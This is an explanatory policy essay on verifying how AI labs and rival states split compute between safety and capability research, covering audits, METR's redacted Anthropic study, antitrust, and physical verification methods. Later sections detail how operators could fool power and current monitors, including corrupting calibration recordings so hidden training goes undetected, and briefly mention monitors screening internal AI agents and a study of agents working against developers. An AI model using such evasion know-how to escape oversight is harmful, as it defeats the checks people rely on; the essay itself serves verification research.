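Without a common standard, "audited" could describe very different degrees of scrutiny. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make audits comparable. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. A rival would want to know the assurance level as much as the compute figure itself. A week-long audit of records selected by the company would be near the bottom of the scale, and the verification Dean and Larsen want for a slowdown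 would have to be near the top.

European rules come closer to the subject of compute shares. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the people responsible for managing systemic risks appropriate resources, including computing power. The code gives no percentage. A regulator could ask whether a safety team had enough chips for its job, which is arguably a better question than whether it had a fifth of the company's chips. But a rival couldn't use the answer to work out how fast the company was moving.

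### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has also carried out the best test so far of what an outsider can learn from deep access and then make public. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study began before the embedded program and is separate from it. It wasn't an audit of compute shares, but METR needed much of the same information that a compute auditor would.

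uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the study's opening pages, lists what METR saw. The data covered both main stages of training and the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, forecasts for future models, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Nobody outside could have ruled that out, so in this respect the access worked. METR looked at confidential compute figures and told the public what followed from them without printing the figures.

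However, the public could not check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow Anthropic down.

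This matters more because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The team disagreed internally, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Another competent group might have reached a different answer from the same files. METR says that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

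A compute disclosure should need less judgment than that, because it would be based on a log of jobs, and the estimate of acceleration had no similar record to draw on. An auditor calculates a share by adding up hours and dividing, and the hardest decisions are about which jobs belong in which category. Two auditors who applied the same definitions to the same log should get similar figures. If they didn't, readers would learn that the definitions were poor.

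METR's other finding may be the strongest argument for giving auditors access. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and shared a private version with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

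METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public statement wasn't exactly false, since the central estimate was below two, so a law against false statements would probably not have covered it. No reader could have known what Anthropic had left out. METR noticed because it had both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

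A company that spent 49 percent of its compute on capability research could accurately say "Less than half of our compute goes to capability research" and leave most readers with the wrong impression. An auditor who could publish the actual number, or at least object to the wording, would prevent that.

### Who chooses the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence. METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they do give it access and let it use their models for free, including for its own research. An organization that studies the most advanced models can't do much of its work without access from the companies, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them even if they don't pay it.

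This doesn't seem to have silenced METR. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other things, it criticized the small sample and vague questions in a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic gave METR more access after that. The November reports were also awkward for Anthropic, since they came out two weeks before its shares began trading and while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

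That evidence covers only one evaluator and one company over a few months. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it. This would exclude the worst conflicts of interest, but the company still decides who qualifies. A less confident company could choose a more agreeable auditor, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. The banking comparison is weakest here, because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, and a bank can't replace them if it dislikes their conclusions.

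Letting a public body appoint the auditor would deal with much of this, as would giving auditors fixed terms that a company can't cut short. Rivals could also insist on approving each other's auditors, as opposing parties sometimes do with arbitrators. Lifland says only that the audits should ideally have government support. For now, METR more modestly asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews seem especially important after OpenAI fired three researchers who had dealt with outside safety groups, whatever the reason for the firings.

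An audit team may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them, and says six evaluators who also have to design their own tests will struggle just to keep up with their reading. He would still rather have the evaluators than not.

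Krell is surely right about a general safety audit. A compute audit is narrower, and software can do much of it, such as comparing millions of log entries with billing records. If six people divided up the 30 sampled projects, each would have five to investigate every two weeks. That is plausible for projects with cooperative owners and good documentation, but searching for compute that isn't in the log could easily occupy all six.

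### Trade secrets

Companies worry that an auditor's report will help their competitors. Reuters reports that before the October announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. The same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Anthropic names compute and training information as commercially sensitive material that it can't share with the public.

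Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's study in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and so increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable but also convenient, because it would justify withholding nearly anything that gives a company an advantage. An outsider can't tell how often Anthropic redacted material to reduce that danger rather than to protect its advantage.

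Redactions can be lighter than this. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might work against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Presumably, describing how a model misbehaves helps competitors less than describing how to build a better one.

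A compute disclosure falls between these two cases. A rival that learns a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research still doesn't know which experiments worked. But reports every two weeks might show when a company was preparing a large training run, and the descriptions of sampled projects could reveal more. Publishing after a delay, or averaging over a quarter, would hide the timing but also make warnings slower. Anthropic has already disclosed some of this information in its stock-market filing and in its one-week estimate of safety's share of compute.

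Alternatively, the auditor could publish only a verdict. Lifland notes that the scheme needs verification more than it needs public figures. If a company had promised safety at least 20 percent, the auditor could examine everything and announce whether the company had kept its promise. Competitors would learn almost nothing else, but they would have to trust the auditor completely, as METR's readers did. A yes also wouldn't show whether the company had reached 20 percent easily or only by interpreting the categories generously.

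### Antitrust law

If companies use audited figures to slow down together, they may run into antitrust law. US law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to do less research or hold back better products could look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination that would help most is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

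Disclosure could even make the legal problem worse. Members of a cartel need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement, and AI companies would learn much more about one another from audited compute figures than the firms in Green and Porter's model learn from a market price. Supporters want this information shared for the sake of safety, but a regulator might worry that companies would also use it to avoid competing on price or quality.

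A company takes less legal risk if it publishes its own figures to everyone and decides for itself how to use its chips than if it exchanges figures privately with competitors. So the law probably does little to prevent disclosure itself. The risk rises when a company promises to hold back only if its rivals do, and the rivals reply in kind, because such promises begin to resemble an agreement. But these conditional promises are also the kind most likely to keep the labs cooperating.

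Legislation could remove the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a legal limit are not making an agreement with each other. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal framework for frontier AI that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Congress could also give companies a narrow exemption for agreements about safety. Until Congress does either, a company can safely show its rivals how it uses its compute, but it should probably talk to a lawyer before asking them to match it.

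## The case that rival states need physical evidence

The auditing schemes proposed for AI companies rely on courts, contracts and regulators that bind both the company and its auditor. Rival states answer to no such shared authority. If the United States promised China that a fifth of its AI compute would go to safety research, a favorable report from an American nonprofit would prove little to Beijing, because Washington could put pressure on the nonprofit or keep it out of certain buildings. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese auditor. Researchers who study agreements between rival states therefore look for evidence that even a government would struggle to fake, such as chip counts, recorded data traffic and electricity use.

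### What a state would be promising

A government could promise a share of the compute it owns or a share of all the compute in its jurisdiction. A promise about its own chips would be easy to keep but would cover little, because companies own most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. To keep a promise about the whole jurisdiction, a government would have to order those companies to change how they use their chips, or pay for enough safety compute itself to meet the promised share.

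It also isn't obvious which chips belong to which country. A Chinese company might rent American-owned chips in a data center in Malaysia, and each of the three governments could count that compute as its own or leave it for the others to count. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. That would make the American total easier to define. Chips owned by armies and intelligence agencies are a harder problem, because a government would want to exempt them and they are probably the ones its rival worries about most.

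A state can overstate its safety share by hiding chips. Suppose it declares a million chips and uses 200,000 of them, or 20 percent, for safety. If it also has 250,000 hidden chips doing capability research, the true share is 16 percent. A rival would probably care more that the state has 1.05 million chips doing other work when it has admitted to only 800,000.

A national pledge also depends on the government enforcing it domestically. If a company secretly breaks the national rule, its government may have helped or been fooled. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a government that failed to report one would come under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

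*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, plans for the worst case. It assumes that a government and all its companies are colluding to deceive the inspectors, and that the inspectors' own government and companies are colluding to steal secrets. Neither side can then choose the auditor, because the host state would treat a foreign auditor as a spy and its rival would treat a domestic one as an accomplice in the deception.

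In nuclear arms control, states found two ways around this. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states. But even a neutral inspector needs evidence that the host can't easily fake.

### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues start from a declaration, in which a state reports its large computing clusters and what ran on them. Declared compute is the chips and workloads in that report, and undeclared compute is whatever the state has left out. Inspectors then have the same two tasks as a company's auditor: to check what was declared and to look for what wasn't. Each task has two parts, because a state could cheat in four ways:

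| What inspectors have to establish | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|
| A declared job ran as described | Report a training run as customer service |
| A declared job complies with the rules | Report a banned job truthfully and hope nobody notices |
| Declared data centers did no other large jobs | Run extra work on chips reported as idle |
| No large cluster is missing from the declaration | Build a data center underground |

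A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever of these is easiest, so an inspection system is about as good as its weakest part.

Baker and colleagues aim to detect only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A company with as many chips as OpenAI could reach this scale by diverting 1 percent of them.

Baker and colleagues consider six kinds of evidence, three of which come from people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments have long experience with all three and could start quickly. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, not counting anyone at Microsoft, and any of them might talk. But a state that planned to cheat could choose a small group it trusted and watch them closely. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about it. The other three kinds are technical and come from security features inside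 chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical effects such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around these technical methods until researchers have made much more progress on them.

### Counting chips and inspecting sites

Inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. This inventory would give the denominator of a compute share, but inspectors would still not know what the chips were doing.

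New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data center. But Trump has pointed out that "China makes chips too", so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

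Finding chips that a state already has is much harder. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to shed the same amount of heat, so it tends to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which satellite-image classification software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and an installation of 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

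Those figures describe data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure is about equal to OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2023. They think around a million chips worldwide may be impossible to account for, which puts a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. These estimates use public sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

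Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A state could spread a forbidden training run over several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They also describe chips that report their own location, based on how long signals take to travel to servers around the world. These chips would make some visits unnecessary, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

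Counting chips reveals relatively little. A rival would learn where to aim in a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Inspectors could find out what the chips are doing by recording the data that passes between them. They could do this with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. In Cankaya's design, the taps reduce the traffic to hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the underlying data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.

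Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random. The operator must load the matching data into a sealed computing room inside the facility, where machines check it against its fingerprint and repeat the work to see whether it produces the same result. Only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand leaves the room. Each side supplies some of the processors and compares their outputs, so neither has to trust a chip the other made.

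Random checks can be powerful because software can do many of them. Suppose an operator falsifies one workload in a thousand. If inspectors check 5,000 at random, the chance that they pick at least one falsified workload is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. This assumes that the taps caught all the traffic and that rerunning a falsified workload exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might be able to design data and code that pass the test even though it hasn't done the work.

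This method could establish more than any other method outside the chip, because its record includes a model's inputs and outputs. But it is far from ready, and Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks security experts to find its mistakes. The system is meant to use existing parts, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors. Baker and colleagues think that tapping all the traffic between individual chips would require redesigning some proprietary equipment. Taps placed farther from the chips would be easier to install but would miss some of the traffic.

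A failed check could also mean that the state cheated, that the software had a bug, or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but they can't excuse every mismatch either, because a cheater could then always blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

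The host would have to let its rival's equipment into some of its most secret buildings. Security services would surely object, even though in principle the rival learns only the agreed answers.

### Guarantees built into chips

Some AI chips already have security features that could support verification. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then sign a record of each job's code, data and resulting model, and the operator couldn't alter the record without leaving a trace. Confidential computing lets an inspector test a company's model without either side seeing the other's files. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted safety evaluations this way with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

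Records made inside the chip could be more complete than anything an outside device collects, while still keeping the contents confidential. But the inspected state owns the chip that produces the evidence. Baker and colleagues also describe a poor security record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips designed in the United States, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

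Engineers could instead attach a separate secure processor to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Another proposal is to make chips stop working unless they receive regular approval, so that a hidden data center would soon become useless. But a state that accepted such chips might be giving its rival the power to shut down the state's AI industry, unless a shutdown required several parties to agree.

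### What a power meter can show

A meter on the power cable doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much secret work an operator could do without the meter giving it away. They write a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is overhead such as cooling. An inspector can measure P but not r, and the operator can change r by altering the voltage, the number format or the data. The same reading could therefore mean a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work.

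Suppose a declared job uses half of a machine's capacity, and each operation could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. The operator secretly runs the job at 1 unit per operation. The inspector has to allow for 1.5, which leaves half a unit to spare for each declared operation. If hidden operations also take 1 unit each, the operator can hide half as many operations as it declared, using a quarter of the machine's capacity.

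Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because capacity is calculated for the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one. The worst case combines every assumption that favors a cheater, and these may not all hold at once, but the researchers found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. When they assumed that inspectors could repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. So a meter is much more useful when inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

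Meters look more promising for detecting training. When many chips train a model together, they calculate, pause to exchange results, and calculate again, roughly once a second. The whole data center's power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows the cycle even when its speed drifts. Using five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

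They also tried eight ways to disguise training. The most effective one drastically varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. However, the power readings were simulated, and the software would also flag any other work with a similar cycle.

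### Kimpson's experiment

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested on a real chip whether a monitor could recognize the work an operator declared and raise an alarm for everything else. Such a monitor wouldn't need to recognize training.

Kimpson clamped a probe around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained small language models and ran inference with them. He fitted a statistical model only to the declared work, idling and inference, and set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of the same kinds of work. He then tested the method on training run openly and disguised in five ways: alternating it with inference, running both at once, disturbing the timing of the training steps in two ways, and lowering the chip's power limit.

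The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson alternated training with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half hour of inference, but so short a test is consistent with a rate as high as six false alarms an hour. An operator with tens of thousands of chips would need evidence of a much lower rate.

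The method depends on good recordings of the declared work, but the operator controls the chip while the inspector makes them. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings altogether, the monitor sounded an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure, because the inspector would know something was wrong. When he left idling out of the statistical model but included it in the threshold recordings, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarm on the declared work either, so the failure was silent.

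An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by running a little training during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold, detection of the best-hidden training run fell from 100 percent to zero. If an inspector had run some known training to check that the alarm went off, the corrupted monitor would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary, undisguised training.

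Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording closely enough to be sure that no training was running, and test the monitor with well-hidden training too. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor based on one session's recordings falsely flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days.

The test used one chip and one small model, and the disguises didn't adapt to the monitor, as a state's surely would. A state serving many models would also have to declare many more kinds of work, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method handles that. Still, a current probe is cheap compared with the alternatives and reveals no code, data or model weights, although a long record could show a rival when a state was running a large workload.

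### Training is not the same as capability research

The sensors separate training from inference, or declared work from undeclared work, but they can't separate safety research from capability research, because training runs for either purpose can draw the same power. A lab can also use inference either to test a model for danger or to generate training data for a stronger one. If sensors showed that 60 percent of a country's compute went to training and 40 percent to inference, the safety share could still be anything from zero to 100 percent.

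Kimpson's monitor is even further from measuring purpose. Its alarm was on for 99.8 percent of the time the chip spent on undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. It also flagged training runs that discarded every update and left the model unchanged. Inspectors can learn from an alarm only that the chip did something outside the declaration, and they then have to find out what it was.

Network taps and signed records could provide better evidence of purpose because they cover code and data. Someone would still have to judge what a job was for, which is hard even when the company is trying to help the auditor. Cankaya thinks a figure for the split between training and inference is too coarse to stop covert AI development, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. But that level of detail is what a state would least like its rival to see.

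### Enough evidence, but not too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain how this conflict can prevent agreements that both sides would like to have. Inspectors have to see enough to expose cheating, but a state won't let them see so much that its rival gains a military advantage. Let a be the least transparency that would expose cheating in time and b the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

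a ≤ b.

If a is larger than b, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War.

AI could easily make *b* very low, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, while an inspector can see a missile without acquiring it. Even a chip count may be sensitive for China, since an accurate one would show the United States how well its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China were working. A promise about safety research also makes *a* unusually high, because inspectors have to look at the work to judge its purpose. Sealed computing rooms and agreed answers are meant to raise *b* without lowering the quality of the evidence. A promise about total compute would need less detail, because inspectors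 wouldn't have to know what any job was for.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar problem. It allows work with dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes, but a vaccine laboratory can own the same equipment as a weapons laboratory. The treaty has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheaters and would endanger biodefense and trade secrets.

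Rival states have considered a percentage promise before. In 1973 the UN General Assembly backed a Soviet proposal that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent and give part of the savings to poorer countries. UN experts then spent years working out how to compare budgets across countries with different currencies, prices and definitions of military spending. In 1980 the General Assembly adopted a standard reporting form, but the five never agreed to the cut.

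In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev put the Soviet defense budget at 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the earlier official figure. The Soviet Union could have announced a 10 percent cut to the official figure and moved the money into the undisclosed part of the budget. Compute is easier to compare than military spending, because engineers can test how fast two chips are without an exchange rate. But a state with undeclared chips could still promise a share of its declared compute to safety and move the displaced work onto the undeclared chips.

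### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for verifiable agreements with China. The proposal wasn't very attractive to Beijing. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that he also wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China and better protection against technology theft, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

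Trump dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks told companies frightened by their own models to slow down if they wanted to and stop pretending they needed permission. This is reasonable advice for a company worried only about its own models, but it doesn't help one that expects its rivals to carry on.

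China's foreign ministry was just as unreceptive. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, its spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports. The state-backed Global Times wrote that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. But China's internet regulator issued an updated safety framework that stressed the need to watch for AI developing beyond human control. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

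The two governments then agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

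The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, so the guardrails could be anything from a hotline to a treaty. At the summit in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Neither government has announced that it will let the other count its chips. A promise about human control of weapons would be at least as hard to check as a promise about compute.

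Some people at the companies want Washington to prepare for a deal rather than make one immediately. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signers of a statement reproduced in the newsletter of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. The signers want Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This support may be easier to get than a treaty, because the government could pay for trials of meters and network taps in American data centers before agreeing on anything with China.

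## Whether safety work can be told apart from capability work

Even with a complete list of a company's jobs, and the code and data behind each one, inspectors would still have to decide which jobs were safety research. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is a fair description of compute hours, but the company decided which hours to call safety, so a skeptic can accept every hour in the log and still doubt the pledge.

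### Four jobs that are hard to label

In early 2022 OpenAI described how it had trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. The company presented this as alignment research because it made the model more likely to do what users wanted. The training also made the model far more useful. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the largest version this way took less than 2 percent as much compute as the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT later that year. An engineer could honestly have logged the job as either safety work or product development.

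Testing for dangerous abilities is also hard to separate from capability work. A company testing whether a model can break into computers has to get the best performance out of it, or the test will understate the danger. Its engineers may give the model better tools and prompts, which would also help it with ordinary programming. They could then train on the transcripts of its successful attempts. In the sample log that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their auditing scheme, one research job lists a script called "evals.py" and a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". The second name presumably refers to reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that score a model's attempts. A company can use the same environments to measure a model or to train it, so an auditor couldn't tell from the names alone whether this job was safety work or capability work.

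Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, may not show its capability benefit until later. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, Stanford researchers used a test based on induction heads to help design H3, an alternative to the standard architecture for language models. If Anthropic had been publishing compute reports every two weeks, it would have had to label the original work as safety or capability months before anyone could know about H3.

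Companies also monitor the AI agents that do their research. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that an automated monitor screened every action before it ran. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterward, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

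Monitoring AI agents is safety work in an obvious sense, but it also lets a company run more agents on capability research without a person watching each one. Suppose monitoring takes 5 percent as much compute as the agents it covers. A company that doubled its automated capability research would double its monitoring too, and could report the increase as growth in safety work. Dean and Larsen's log would record which jobs each monitor watches. But the safeguards category in their published report covers monitors that check for misuse, and it isn't obvious that a company's monitoring of its own research agents belongs there.

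### Going by purpose or by effect

The most natural rule counts a job as safety research if the people running it meant it to make AI safer. This matches how researchers describe their own work, and a safety project still counts if it turns out to have other uses.

Judging work by its purpose is difficult because the company supplies the evidence. Better reasoning could help a model check other models' work, and a longer memory could help it monitor long transcripts, so a manager could describe either project as oversight research without changing any code, and might partly believe it. Even if the log links an agent's experiments to the request behind them, that request may be as vague as "make the model more reliable".

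Dean and Larsen's rule classifies a job as capability research if it produces any gain in capabilities, even if the company says the job was for safety. The company could still try splitting a project in two. It might spend 10,000 GPU-hours having a model generate transcripts, call that a safety test, and then spend 100 GPU-hours training a stronger model on them. The proposed log should expose this, because it tracks output that feeds into training. It would not expose a researcher who learned something from the safety project and applied it elsewhere, since no data would pass between the jobs.

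The effect rule also penalizes much good-faith safety work. If researchers find a more efficient way to spot a model's mistakes, they have probably also found a way to train it better, so their project stops counting as safety. A company would score higher by funding safety research with no other use, even if that research did less to make AI safe.

The two rules can differ greatly. Suppose a company's interpretability findings improve training, its monitoring lets it run more research agents, and it keeps the results of its danger tests out of training.

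| Work | Share of research compute | Going by purpose | Going by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training methods | 76% | Capability | Capability |
| Teaching models to follow instructions | 10% | Safety | Capability |
| Monitoring internal agents | 5% | Safety | Capability |
| Interpretability | 4% | Safety | Capability |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 3% | Safety | Safety |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2% | Safety | Safety |
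| **Reported safety share** | | **24%** | **5%** |

If the company had promised 20 percent, it would have kept its promise under one rule and fallen far short under the other, even though the jobs and chips were the same.

Dean and Larsen's definitions vary in strictness. They define capability compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", but they define non-capability research as having "minimal" ones, and they count internal inference as safety if it has no "significant" ones. Much interpretability work probably falls somewhere between "any" and "significant". They don't think the exact definition is very important, provided that a company can't use its non-capability compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. This makes sense for verifying a slowdown, because if capability research takes 64 percent of a company's compute, reclassifying a project that uses 2 percent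 hardly changes that figure. But if safety research takes only 4 percent, reclassifying the same project as capability research cuts the safety share in half.

### Other ways to draw the line

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has a proposal that avoids some of this problem. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from those activities into running models for customers, building applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. An auditor would mainly have to recognize the risky activities. A borderline project would cause less trouble, because the company could comply by using the chips to run models for customers instead. However, the proposal would do little to help anyone check a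 promise to do more safety research, and a company could look for capability research that policymakers had failed to list.

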